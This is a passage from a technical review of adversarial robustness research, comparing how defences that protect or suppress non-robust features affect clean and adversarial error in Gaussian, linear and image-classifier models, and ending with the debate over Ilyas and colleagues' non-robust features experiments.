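Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples a classifier needs with and without an attacker. Their data form two Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions. An example with label $y$ is $y\theta^{*}$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ inputs. The vector $\theta^{*}$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1, but $\sigma$ can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise in any single input can therefore be much larger than the signal, but the signals add up across inputs.

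One example is enough to classify clean inputs. Suppose the classifier's weights are that example multiplied by its label. On a new input, the signal in its score is about $d$, and the largest noise term is typically about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, a small fraction of $d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is then at most 1%.

These weights are easy to attack because they consist mostly of noise. Averaging $n$ examples cuts the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far an $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the margin, is then at most about $d\,(1+\sigma/\sqrt n)$. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the signal of $d$ survives the attack if

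$$\epsilon\left(1+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

is comfortably below 1. With $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$ and a small budget, this requires $n$ to be proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$, so four times as many inputs call for twice as many examples.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every algorithm has an adversarial error close to 50%, which a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

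The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data as well as the attack. In a second model, every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, much as most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand attacks. But a classifier that first rounds each value to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes small perturbations and needs no more data than ordinary learning.

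In the two-cloud model, enough data bring the adversarial error down to 1% because the clouds lie far apart. In the model of Tanner and colleagues, the decision boundary runs through the middle of a single cloud. Some inputs always lie close enough to the boundary for the attacker to move them across it, so the adversarial error levels off above zero as data grow.

### More data can raise clean error

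Two papers describe cases where more data makes adversarially trained classifiers worse on clean inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied the difference in clean loss between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the clean loss of the adversarially trained classifier itself.

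Both papers analyse two Gaussian classes with the simplest loss, the negative margin, and cap the size of each weight at $W$. Training then treats each input separately. Let $u$ be the average over the training examples of the input times the label. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, adversarial training chooses the weight $w$ that maximises

$$w\,u-\epsilon\,|w|$$

The best choice is a weight of size $W$ with the same sign as $u$ if $|u|$ exceeds $\epsilon$, and zero otherwise.

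If the true mean $\mu$ of the input times the label is below the budget $\epsilon$, an attacker can shift the input by more than $\mu$, which makes it a non-robust feature. With few examples, the sample mean $u$ is noisy and often exceeds $\epsilon$ by chance, so training sometimes keeps the feature. With many examples, $u$ settles near $\mu$ and training drops it. For a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and a budget of 1.5, the average weight is $0.30\,W$ with one example, $0.16\,W$ with 16 and $0.006\,W$ with 100. More data make the classifier worse on clean inputs here because adversarial training suppresses the feature more reliably.

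If the budget is below the mean $\mu$, the feature is robust, and adversarial training keeps it once there is enough data. As data grow, the gap between adversarial and ordinary training first widens, then shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues give bounds on the turning point. With a standard deviation of $2\mu$ and a budget of $0.9\mu$, the gap widens for at least the first 18 training examples.

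Both papers contain a mistake in the formula for the trained weight. When $|u|$ is below the budget, their formula gives a weight of size $W$ with the opposite sign to $u$, although a weight of zero has a lower training loss. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the mistake doubles the gap but does not change when it grows or shrinks. The mistake matters more in Min and colleagues' paper, which describes a "medium" regime, with budgets slightly below $\mu$, where the clean loss falls, rises and falls again as data accumulate. With the correct weight, the loss in this regime falls steadily.

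Their experiments with other losses also provide evidence that more data can hurt. When they measured classification error on one-dimensional data with a mean of 1, it rose with more data for budgets above 1, and rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1. For a support vector machine, which looks for a wide margin between the classes, more data raised the test loss at a budget of 0.7, although each input had a mean of 1.

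Neither paper measures adversarial error, so these results do not count against protection or suppression.

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, measured error under attack in a regression problem, using a two-layer network with fixed random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. With a weak attack, no label noise and at least 100 examples per input variable, this error rose steadily with the ratio of trained weights to examples. Adding data lowers this ratio, and they regard their results as consistent with studies in which more data reduced the trade-off between clean and robust performance.

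### One type of feature

Tanner and colleagues prove that the adversarial error approaches a constant as the sample complexity ratio $\alpha$ grows. This constant is zero only if there is neither label noise nor an attacker. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns data with a single block, in which all features have the same variance, relevance, exposure and protection. For large enough $\alpha$,

$$\big|E_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon_g,\varepsilon_t)-E_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon_g,0)\big| < \frac{M_1}{\alpha}$$

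where $\varepsilon_g$ is the attack budget, $\varepsilon_t$ the training budget and $M_1$ a constant. A similar bound holds for clean error. Ten times as much data thus cuts the largest possible effect of adversarial training by a factor of ten, whether that effect is good or bad.

The weight formula from the last section explains this result. In a single block, protection divided by variance is the same for every feature, so all the weights shrink by the same factor. Training therefore changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. The length affects neither the predictions nor the vulnerability, because changing it scales the effects of an attack and an ordinary input on the score by the same factor.

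As the training set grows, the adversarial error approaches a limit that depends on the data and the attacker. Without label noise, the limit at an attack budget of 0.2 is 22.3% if the features have a variance of 0.5 and 11.2% if they have a variance of 2. The training budget does not change these limits. Tanner and colleagues simulated both variances with a little label noise, and the curves for different training budgets drew closer together as $\alpha$ rose.

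When data of this kind are plentiful, adversarial training appears pointless. This result may not apply to data with a separate group of non-robust features to protect or suppress, which these data lack.

### Two types of feature

With two blocks, the direction of the weight vector depends on the defence, and the differences persist no matter how much data there are. Tanner and colleagues compared the 2:1, 1:1 and 1:2 defences from the previous section at an attack budget of 0.2.

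Adversarial error levelled off at a different value for each defence. Protecting the non-robust block more raised clean error but lowered boundary error. Most of the adversarial error was clean error when data were scarce and boundary error when data were abundant, so protection becomes more valuable as data grow.

In an appendix, Tanner and colleagues report that protecting the non-robust features gave the smallest adversarial error of the three defences at high $\alpha$. The ranking was the same when they replaced the full inner maximisation with a single gradient step, and the differences were larger.

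Their comparison does not include full suppression, but their error formulas make it easy to add. With abundant data and no label noise, the errors in the two-block model depend only on $w$, the weight on a non-robust feature relative to a robust one. With the equal blocks and scaled variances from the last section, the three summary statistics become

$$m=\frac{1.923+0.077\,w}{2},\qquad q=\frac{1.923+0.077\,w^2}{2},\qquad A=\frac{1+w^2}{2}$$

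The correlation with the teacher simplifies to $r=m/\sqrt q$, and the formula for the attack's reach is unchanged.

For the 1:2 defence, $w=0.38$, which gives $m=0.976$, $q=0.967$ and $A=0.572$. The correlation is 0.9926, so clean error is $\arccos(0.9926)/\pi=3.9\%$. At a budget of 0.2, the attack can shift the score by up to 0.154 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for a classifier that copies the teacher. The boundary-error integral gives 8.8%, so the total adversarial error is 12.7%.

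The table repeats the calculation for the other defences, using the relative weights from the last section. It sets $c$, the constant that grows with the training budget, to 0.1. These figures do not appear in the paper, and some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| Defence | Relative weight | Clean error | Boundary error, budget 0.2 | Adversarial error, budget 0.2 | Boundary error, budget 1.0 | Adversarial error, budget 1.0 |
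|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Protect the robust block more | 0.57 | 2.7% | 10.5% | 13.2% | 56.4% | 59.0% |
| Uniform | 0.46 | 3.4% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| Protect the non-robust block more | 0.38 | 3.9% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 52.0% | 55.8% |
| Suppress the non-robust block | 0.00 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

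At the smaller budget, partial reliance on the non-robust block gives the lowest adversarial error. Suppression has the lowest boundary error, but it raises clean error by more than it reduces boundary error. The 1:2 defence has an adversarial error only about 0.1 points lower than the uniform one. At the larger budget, each reduction in the block's weight lowers adversarial error, so suppression gives the lowest.

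Partial reliance does well because the first clean errors add almost nothing to adversarial error. Adversarial error consists of all inputs within the attack's reach of the boundary, plus the inputs beyond that reach that the classifier gets wrong. When the classifier moves slightly away from the teacher, its new mistakes fall on inputs close to the boundary. An attacker could already flip those inputs, so they add nothing to the total. Mistakes appear beyond the attack's reach only after a larger move.

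The best relative weight falls smoothly as the attack budget grows, from about 0.85 at a budget of 0.05 to 0.35 at 0.2, 0.18 at 0.3 and practically zero at 1.0. Suppression and the 1:2 defence have equal adversarial error at a budget of about 0.285. At 0.5, suppression has the lower error, 28.4% against 29.9%.

This advantage is partly due to the fixed training strength. A much stronger uniform defence lowers the relative weight to nearly 0.04. The adversarial error is then 28.3% at a budget of 0.5, slightly lower than with suppression, and 53.0% at a budget of 1.0, almost the same as with suppression. Deleting the non-robust features and protecting them heavily therefore give similar results against strong attacks, but deleting them is worse against weak ones.

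The advantage at a budget of 1.0 also has little practical value, because every adversarial error in that column is above 50%. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a lower error.

### When shifting protection lowers the total error

Proposition 4.2 in the paper concerns whether moving a little of an existing defence's protection from one block to another reduces adversarial error. The attacker can move every feature equally far, so the first block, which has higher variance, is more robust.

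According to the proposition as printed, shifting protection from the second block to the first raises clean error and lowers boundary error. This contradicts the paper's discussion of its simulations, in which protecting the non-robust block had those effects.

The derivation in Appendix C.4 supports the discussion, because its terms for extra protection of the robust block raise both the classifier's correlation with the teacher and the attack's reach. A higher correlation lowers clean error, and a longer reach raises boundary error. The weight formula and the table above agree with this derivation. One sentence in the appendix describes the shift in the opposite direction, which adds to the confusion. The proposition's signs are right if protection moves towards the non-robust block.

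The proposition also gives a condition for the shift to lower the total error. Let $r_0$ be the correlation before the shift and $u_0=\sqrt{A/q}$ the attack's reach per unit of budget. Without label noise, and written with the standard Gaussian density $\varphi$ and its cumulative distribution $\Phi$, the condition is equivalent to

$$\varepsilon_g\,\Phi(x) < \frac{\varphi(x)}{\sqrt{1-r_0^2}},\qquad x=\frac{r_0\,u_0\,\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt{1-r_0^2}}$$

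Tanner and colleagues note that the inequality always holds for small enough budgets, because only the left side goes to zero as $\varepsilon_g$ does.

The condition needs two corrections, one of which is to multiply its left side by $u'/r'$, where $u'$ and $r'$ are the rates at which the reach and the correlation change during the shift. This ratio appears in the appendix's expansion of the errors but not in the printed condition. In the two-block example with a uniform defence, the ratio is about 14. At a budget of 0.2, including it raises the left side from 0.19 to 2.5, above the right side's 1.2.

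The direction of the shift also matters. The inequality follows from the expansion when $r'$ is positive, which means that clean error is falling and protection is moving away from the non-robust block. The non-robust features should therefore get less protection when the corrected condition holds and more when the inequality is reversed.

This reading holds at a budget near zero, where there is almost no boundary error to remove, so a shift that raises clean error cannot lower the total. Moving protection towards the robust block lowers the total at small budgets, and moving it towards the non-robust block lowers it at larger ones. Starting from the uniform defence in the table, the switch happens at a budget of about 0.16. A budget of 0.2 is above that, which matches the fall in adversarial error from 12.8% to 12.7% when the non-robust features get extra protection.

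### Many types of feature

Data with two blocks of features leave a wide gap between robust and non-robust features. Tanner and colleagues also applied a uniform attack and a uniform defence to the data from the last section, where the $i$-th feature's variance is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. These data have 1,000 features, and all the teacher weights have the same typical size. With abundant data, adversarial training again raised clean error and lowered boundary error, but adversarial error did not always fall. Steeper declines in variance produced more non-robust features.

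Only the first 13 of the 1,000 features in this example are robust by the paper's measure when it is applied to each feature separately at a budget of 0.2. These 13 account for about 81% of the variation in the teacher's score, and the other 987 together account for about 19%.

The same formulas allow a comparison of graded protection with outright deletion in this setting, again assuming abundant data and noise-free labels. The suppressing classifier keeps the teacher's weights on the highest-variance features and deletes the rest, using the cut-off that minimises adversarial error.

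| Defence | Adversarial error, budget 0.2 | Adversarial error, budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 15.9% | 68.3% |
| Best cut-off | 9.9% (keeps about 180 features) | 19.6% (keeps about 20 features) |
| Uniform protection | 8.6% ($c=0.1$) | 17.7% ($c=10$) |

Protection now gives the smaller adversarial error at both budgets. At a budget of 0.2, that error consists of 4.1% clean error and 4.6% boundary error. Both methods have far lower error than in the two-block model, because most of the information is in a few high-variance features that an attack hardly changes.

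Suppression with a cut-off treats features just either side of it completely differently, although they are almost equally useful and almost equally easy to attack. Uniform protection instead reduces the weights gradually. Among linear classifiers with the same clean error, weights reduced in this way limit a uniform attacker the most, as long as that error is no higher than an extremely strong uniform defence would cause. Suppression could match protection only if it also reduced the weights gradually.

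The training strength still has to suit the attack. If the designer expects an attack budget of 0.2 but trains with $c=1$ instead of $c=0.1$, boundary error falls to about 1.9% but clean error rises to 7.9%. The total error is 9.8%, about the same as with the best cut-off.

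## Whether defending a feature must cost accuracy

In the two-block and many-feature examples, every defence that reduced boundary error also raised clean error. Whether a defence must raise clean error depends largely on how the attacked features relate to the label, though some researchers consider the increase unavoidable.

### Data on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which any classifier must lose accuracy to become robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

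A single weak feature is barely correlated with the label, but the average of all $d$ weak features has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03. An attacker who can move every input by $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, which has size 1.

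For attack budgets of at least $2\eta$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier, linear or not, satisfies

$$1 - E_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,E_{\text{clean}}$$

The left side is accuracy under attack. Once the attacker has shifted the weak features of a positive example whose strong feature is correct, it looks just like a clean negative example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can therefore get the first right only by getting the second wrong. The first case is $p/(1-p)$ times as common as the second, so each point of clean error allows at most $p/(1-p)$ points of accuracy under attack.

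If $p$ is 0.95, the ratio is 19:

| Clean error | Highest possible accuracy under attack | Lowest possible boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 4% | 76% | 20% |
| 5% | 95% | 0% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the last row.

More data cannot improve these figures, because the data distribution sets the limit. In the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, a large enough sample was sufficient to train a robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also analysed a linear support vector machine trained with unlimited data. Ordinary training gave more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gave an accuracy of $p$ in both cases.

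They found similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to features that were weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to features below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated features, which is suppression in the strict sense, also produced a robust classifier. Adding more features raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

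The theorem assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse the weak features. If the strong feature is always right, a classifier can use it alone and lose no accuracy. If the attacker can move each input by only $\eta/4$, a classifier that averages the weak features has a clean error of 0.1% and an adversarial error of 1.2%. Both are below the strong feature's 5% error, so there is no reason to give up the weak features.

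One could object that people recognise objects accurately without falling for these attacks, so a robust and accurate classifier must exist for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Even if such a classifier exists, a trained model may still depend on brittle features, and it will then lose accuracy when robust training removes them.

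### Directions that cost nothing to defend

All the weak features in that model help to predict the label. Tanner and colleagues found that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can disappear when the attack concentrates on directions that do not help to predict the label. They set the defence matrix equal to the attack matrix, assumed abundant data and varied the training budget.

When the attack was strongest in directions orthogonal to the teacher's weights, a large enough training budget brought the boundary error to zero, leaving only clean error. (They write that adversarial error falls when the training budget "decreases", but the rest of the passage makes sense only if the budget increases.) When the attack was strongest along the teacher's weights, adversarial error was lowest at an intermediate training budget, so the strength of the training attack needed tuning.

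An example with two inputs shows the difference. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker can move only $x_2$, by up to 0.5. The classifier predicts the sign of $x_1 + w x_2$. The table gives its errors for two labelling rules. One total differs from the sum of its parts because of rounding.

| Weight $w$ on $x_2$ | Clean, label = sign of $x_1$ | Boundary | Adversarial | Clean, label = sign of $x_1 + x_2$ | Boundary | Adversarial |
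|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 15.7% | 40.7% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 10.4% | 25.2% | 10.2% | 11.1% | 21.4% |
| 0.25 | 7.8% | 5.7% | 13.5% | 17.2% | 5.2% | 22.4% |
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Under the first rule, $x_2$ is irrelevant, and a classifier gives it weight only because of chance patterns in a finite training set. The defence reduces that weight, which lowers both clean error and boundary error. Under the second rule, $x_2$ matters as much as $x_1$. Reducing its weight lowers boundary error but raises clean error, and their sum is lowest at a weight of about 0.5.

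Part of this trade-off arises because boundary error excludes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. A more accurate classifier gets more inputs right near its decision boundary, so an attacker has more correct answers to overturn. In Tanner and colleagues' formula, boundary error therefore rises with the classifier's alignment to the teacher if the attack's reach stays the same.

### Attacks that change the right answer

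An attack that fools a perfect copy of the teacher also changes the teacher's own answer. Standard adversarial error still counts this as a mistake, because it compares the classifier's answer for the altered input with the label of the original. Under the second rule, a classifier with $w = 1$ therefore has an adversarial error of 27.6% (first row of the table), even though it applies the true rule exactly.

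Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate genuine failures from cases where the perturbation changes the true score, which determines the probability of each label. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score unchanged. With a linear teacher $\theta_0$, the perturbation $\delta$ must therefore satisfy $\theta_0^\top\delta = 0$.

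The condition for a consistent attack to exist follows from splitting the classifier's weights $\hat\theta$ into a part along the teacher and a part orthogonal to it:

$$\hat\theta_\perp = \hat\theta - \frac{\theta_0^\top\hat\theta}{\theta_0^\top\theta_0}\,\theta_0$$

A perturbation orthogonal to the teacher can change the classifier's score only through $\hat\theta_\perp$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest change is $\varepsilon$ times the length of $\hat\theta_\perp$. A consistent attack on input $x$ therefore exists exactly when

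$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\hat\theta_\perp\rVert_2 \;\ge\; |\hat\theta^\top x|$$

For an unrestricted attack, the full length $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert_2$ replaces $\lVert\hat\theta_\perp\rVert_2$. If $\phi$ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the teacher's, allowing only consistent attacks therefore has the same effect as reducing the budget from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon\sin\phi$.

Suppose every input has variance 1 and the budget is 0.2. An unrestricted attacker can change the prediction on 15.9% of inputs, whatever the classifier's weights. A consistent attacker can do so on 6.9% of inputs if the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the teacher's is 0.9, and on 2.3% if it is 0.99. If the classifier copies the teacher, a consistent attacker can't change any predictions.

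The distinction affects the comparison between protection and suppression. The table below uses the two-block data from the last section, with abundant data, no label noise and an attack budget of 0.2. Consistent error includes clean error and errors caused by consistent attacks, but not those caused by other attacks. The consistent error values are calculated from the formula above and do not appear in the paper.

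| Defence | Standard adversarial error | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Uniform | 12.8% | 6.0% |
| Protect the non-robust block more | 12.7% | 6.9% |
| Suppress the non-robust block | 13.6% | 11.2% |

Ordinary training goes from worst to best. With this much data it recovers the teacher's weights, so it makes no mistakes on clean inputs and leaves a consistent attacker nothing to exploit. Every defence turns the weights away from the teacher's, which adds clean error and creates the orthogonal component that consistent attacks rely on. On this measure, protecting a feature that truly bears on the label does harm, though less than suppressing it.

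The comparison is less one-sided when data are limited. Chance patterns in the training set give the classifier some orthogonal weight even without a defence, and reducing that weight helps. Vilucchio and colleagues note that for teachers whose weights can take any value, even the best possible estimate from a finite sample is slightly misaligned. The clean error of that estimate falls in inverse proportion to the sample complexity ratio. In their calculations, standard and consistent error start at the same value when data are scarce, but consistent error falls faster as data accumulate.

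Consistent error is also an imperfect measure, because it leaves out attacks that change the true score without changing the label. Those attacks still cause real failures, so the error rate under all label-preserving attacks lies between the consistent and standard error rates.

Which end of that range matters more depends on what determines the label. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack on the weak features is not consistent. An ideal observer who knew the data distribution and saw the attacked example would be almost certain that it belonged to the wrong class. By that observer's standard, the classifier is right to change its answer. But if the label records which animal was photographed, changing the pixels does not change the label, and the classifier's new answer is wrong.

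Image labels are mostly of the second kind, so the standard count is usually the better one for small perturbations. Protection is then worth some loss of clean accuracy even when the feature really does predict the label, because an attacker can alter the feature without altering the object. The case is weaker at perturbation budgets where people also start to see a different object, as happened with some of the CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues showed to human volunteers. Training against those perturbations teaches the classifier to ignore changes that should affect the label.

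### When robustness needs no extra data

Apart from any effect on accuracy, robust learning can require more training examples than ordinary learning, as it does in Schmidt and colleagues' model. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu, 2024) identifies conditions under which it needs almost no more.

They study regression with squared-error loss. The average outcome depends on only $k$ directions in a $d$-dimensional input, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. They assume that the input's components along those directions are statistically independent of the rest, and that the attacker's perturbations are bounded in $\ell_2$ norm.

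Under these assumptions, they prove that the best robust predictor needs only the same $k$ directions as ordinary learning. They do this by averaging any predictor's output over the irrelevant part of the input. The averaged predictor does at least as well under attack as the original, because the irrelevant part carries no information about the outcome and can only help the attacker.

This suggests training a two-layer network in two stages. Ordinary training of the first layer finds the relevant directions, and adversarial training of the second layer then learns how to use them. The number of examples the second stage needs does not depend on $d$. If the outcome is a polynomial in a single direction and the inputs are Gaussian, the first stage needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, but ordinary learning needs that many anyway. The second stage can still need many examples,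 because the general bound grows steeply with $k$ and with the precision required.

The relevant directions may themselves be robust or non-robust, so finding them does not remove every trade-off. Take the simplest case, in which the outcome equals the input's component along one direction, with variance 1 and no noise. If the network predicts $s$ times that component, for $s$ between 0 and 1, its average squared error under attack is

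$$(1-s)^2 + \varepsilon^2 s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,s\,(1-s)$$

The paper's version of this formula omits $\varepsilon$ from the last term. For budgets up to about 0.80, the ordinary predictor, $s = 1$, is the best choice under attack, so robustness requires no increase in clean error. At a budget of 1, the best choice is $s = 0.5$, which lowers the error under attack from 1 to 0.90 but raises the clean error from 0 to 0.25. Above a budget of about 1.25, the best choice is to predict zero every time.

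Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested the two-stage method on synthetic data with 100 inputs, one relevant direction and an attack budget of 1. Starting with ordinary training gave a lower error under attack than adversarially training both layers from random weights. Every training step used fresh examples, so a limited training set does not explain the difference. They suggest that adversarial training may be a poor way to learn the first layer in this setting.

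Two linear counterexamples in the paper show that the result depends on its assumptions. If the relevant direction is correlated with others, the best robust weights turn towards high-variance directions, by a formula with the same form as the shrinkage in Tanner and colleagues' model. The two-block data are of this kind, because the teacher uses both blocks equally while their variances differ. The result also fails for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where for small budgets the best robust weights come from moving every weight towards zero by the same amount. Schmidt and colleagues used $\ell_\infty$ attacks and a signal spread over all the inputs, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

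### Matching the penalty to the attack when data are scarce

With small training sets, the choice of penalty on the weights can recover some of the lost robustness. In their 2024 study of regularisation, Vilucchio and colleagues favoured the dual norm of the perturbation against strong attacks. This norm measures how far an attack of a given size can move the classifier's score. Their study also contains a bound that helps explain why the choice of penalty can recover robustness.

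The bound concerns the gap between error under attack on the training set and on new inputs. Its main part is the sum of two terms. The first would be there without an attacker. The second is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt n}\;\max_{w}\lVert w\rVert_{*}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\lVert w\rVert_{*}$ is the dual norm of the weights, and the maximum runs over all the weights that the penalty allows. A penalty that leaves this maximum large gives a poor guarantee, and increasingly so as the budget grows.

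In an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the furthest an attacker can move a linear classifier's score is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose two weight vectors over 1,000 inputs both have a Euclidean length of 1, but the first puts all its weight on one input and the second spreads it evenly. The sum is 1 for the first and 31.6 for the second, so an attacker can move the second classifier's score 31.6 times as far. A ridge penalty is the same for both vectors, whereas a penalty on the sum is much smaller for the first.

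The bound may be far from the actual error, so it is better as an explanation than as a prediction, but exact calculations in the same paper support it. At a budget of 0.2 with little data, the penalty on absolute weights did better because its boundary error was lower. That error approached zero as the sample complexity ratio did, which did not happen with the other two penalties tested. However, a classifier trained on almost no data has a clean error near 50% under any penalty, so the matched penalty only keeps an attacker from making a bad classifier worse.

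With a moderate amount of data, the penalty can also address the genuine failures described earlier. Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) point out that the dual norm limits how far a consistent attack can move the score. A designer can therefore reduce exposure to consistent attacks without knowing the teacher's weights. This helps less as data accumulate, because quadrupling the number of examples halves the attack term in the bound under any of these penalties.

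## Whether non-robust features carry information worth keeping

In the linear models of the last three sections, non-robust features help predict the label by assumption. This assumption needs evidence for photographs, because a pattern that looks like noise to a person might be a quirk of one trained network. Ilyas and colleagues tested it by training a network on images in which, as far as they could arrange it, only the non-robust features matched the labels.

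### Training on images with the wrong labels

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Change the image slightly, within a small budget, so that the network assigns it to the target class. On CIFAR-10 the $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5.
4. Label the altered image with the target class and add it to a new training set.
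5. Train a second network on the new set in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person because, for example, a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat". If the attack in step 3 had exploited only quirks of the first network, the patterns it added would not help classify clean images, and the second network would do badly on the test.

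Ilyas and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. With random targets, the visible content of an image has almost no relation to its new label. With fixed targets, every image of a class gets the same wrong label, such as the next class in the list. The visible content then predicts the training labels well but leads to the wrong answer on every test image, so a network that relied on it would score close to zero.

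| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence despite its lower accuracy, because an attack also moves robust features a little. In the toy problem from the first section, the attack moves the large input by 0.2 towards the target. With random targets, the average product of the large input and the new label rises from 0 to 0.2, so a classifier trained on the large input alone learns the right sign and scores 90% on clean inputs without using the non-robust feature. With fixed targets, the average product rises only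 from −0.8 to −0.6, so the same classifier learns the wrong sign and scores 10%.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found this effect on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear model. It scored 23.5% on clean test images after training on the random-target set, and 6.8% after training on the fixed-target set. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the total for Restricted ImageNet. The leak could be larger than he measured, since a deep network might pick up robust features that a linear model misses. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out this explanation.

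Eric Wallace raised a different doubt in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. The new labels always match the first network's predictions, so the second network may simply be copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying weights. It could only be copying features, which must be useful on clean images or the second network would fail on them.

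### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

The best support for that answer came from a critic, Nakkiran (2019), who built attacks that fool one network but rarely fool others in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained ten extra copies of a ResNet-18 from different random starts. At each step, his attack pushed the target network towards the wrong class and the ten copies towards the correct one. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while a standard attack transferred 52.1% of the time.

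He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. The second column shows how often the new network gave the shifted label, which is the answer the visible content suggests.

| Attack used to build the training set | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\ell_\infty$ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, $\ell_2$ | 33.2% | 27.3% |
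| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new labels agreed with the first network's predictions in every row of the table, yet the new network learned to classify clean images only when trained on images from the standard attacks. That agreement therefore cannot by itself explain the original result. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks trained on their fixed-target set favoured the non-robust features over the visible content, but the table shows that the network followed the visible content more often in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ version.

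Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data have no non-robust features. His images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

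Engstrom and colleagues accept both results, but point out that removing the bugs would still leave a network vulnerable through its useful features. They add that Nakkiran's attacks fit a pattern in their own data. When they trained five network designs on the fixed-target set, the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

Nakkiran makes a stronger objection, arguing that the definition of a non-robust feature is too loose because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real data. For example, a robust feature combined with a fragile term that is useless for prediction would count as "useful but non-robust", although all its information came from the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this. However, they point out that an attack on such a feature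 would flip only the useless term, so a network trained on the fixed-target set would link the robust part to the wrong class and fail on clean images. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition that non-robust features carry useful information.

### How many attacks use real features

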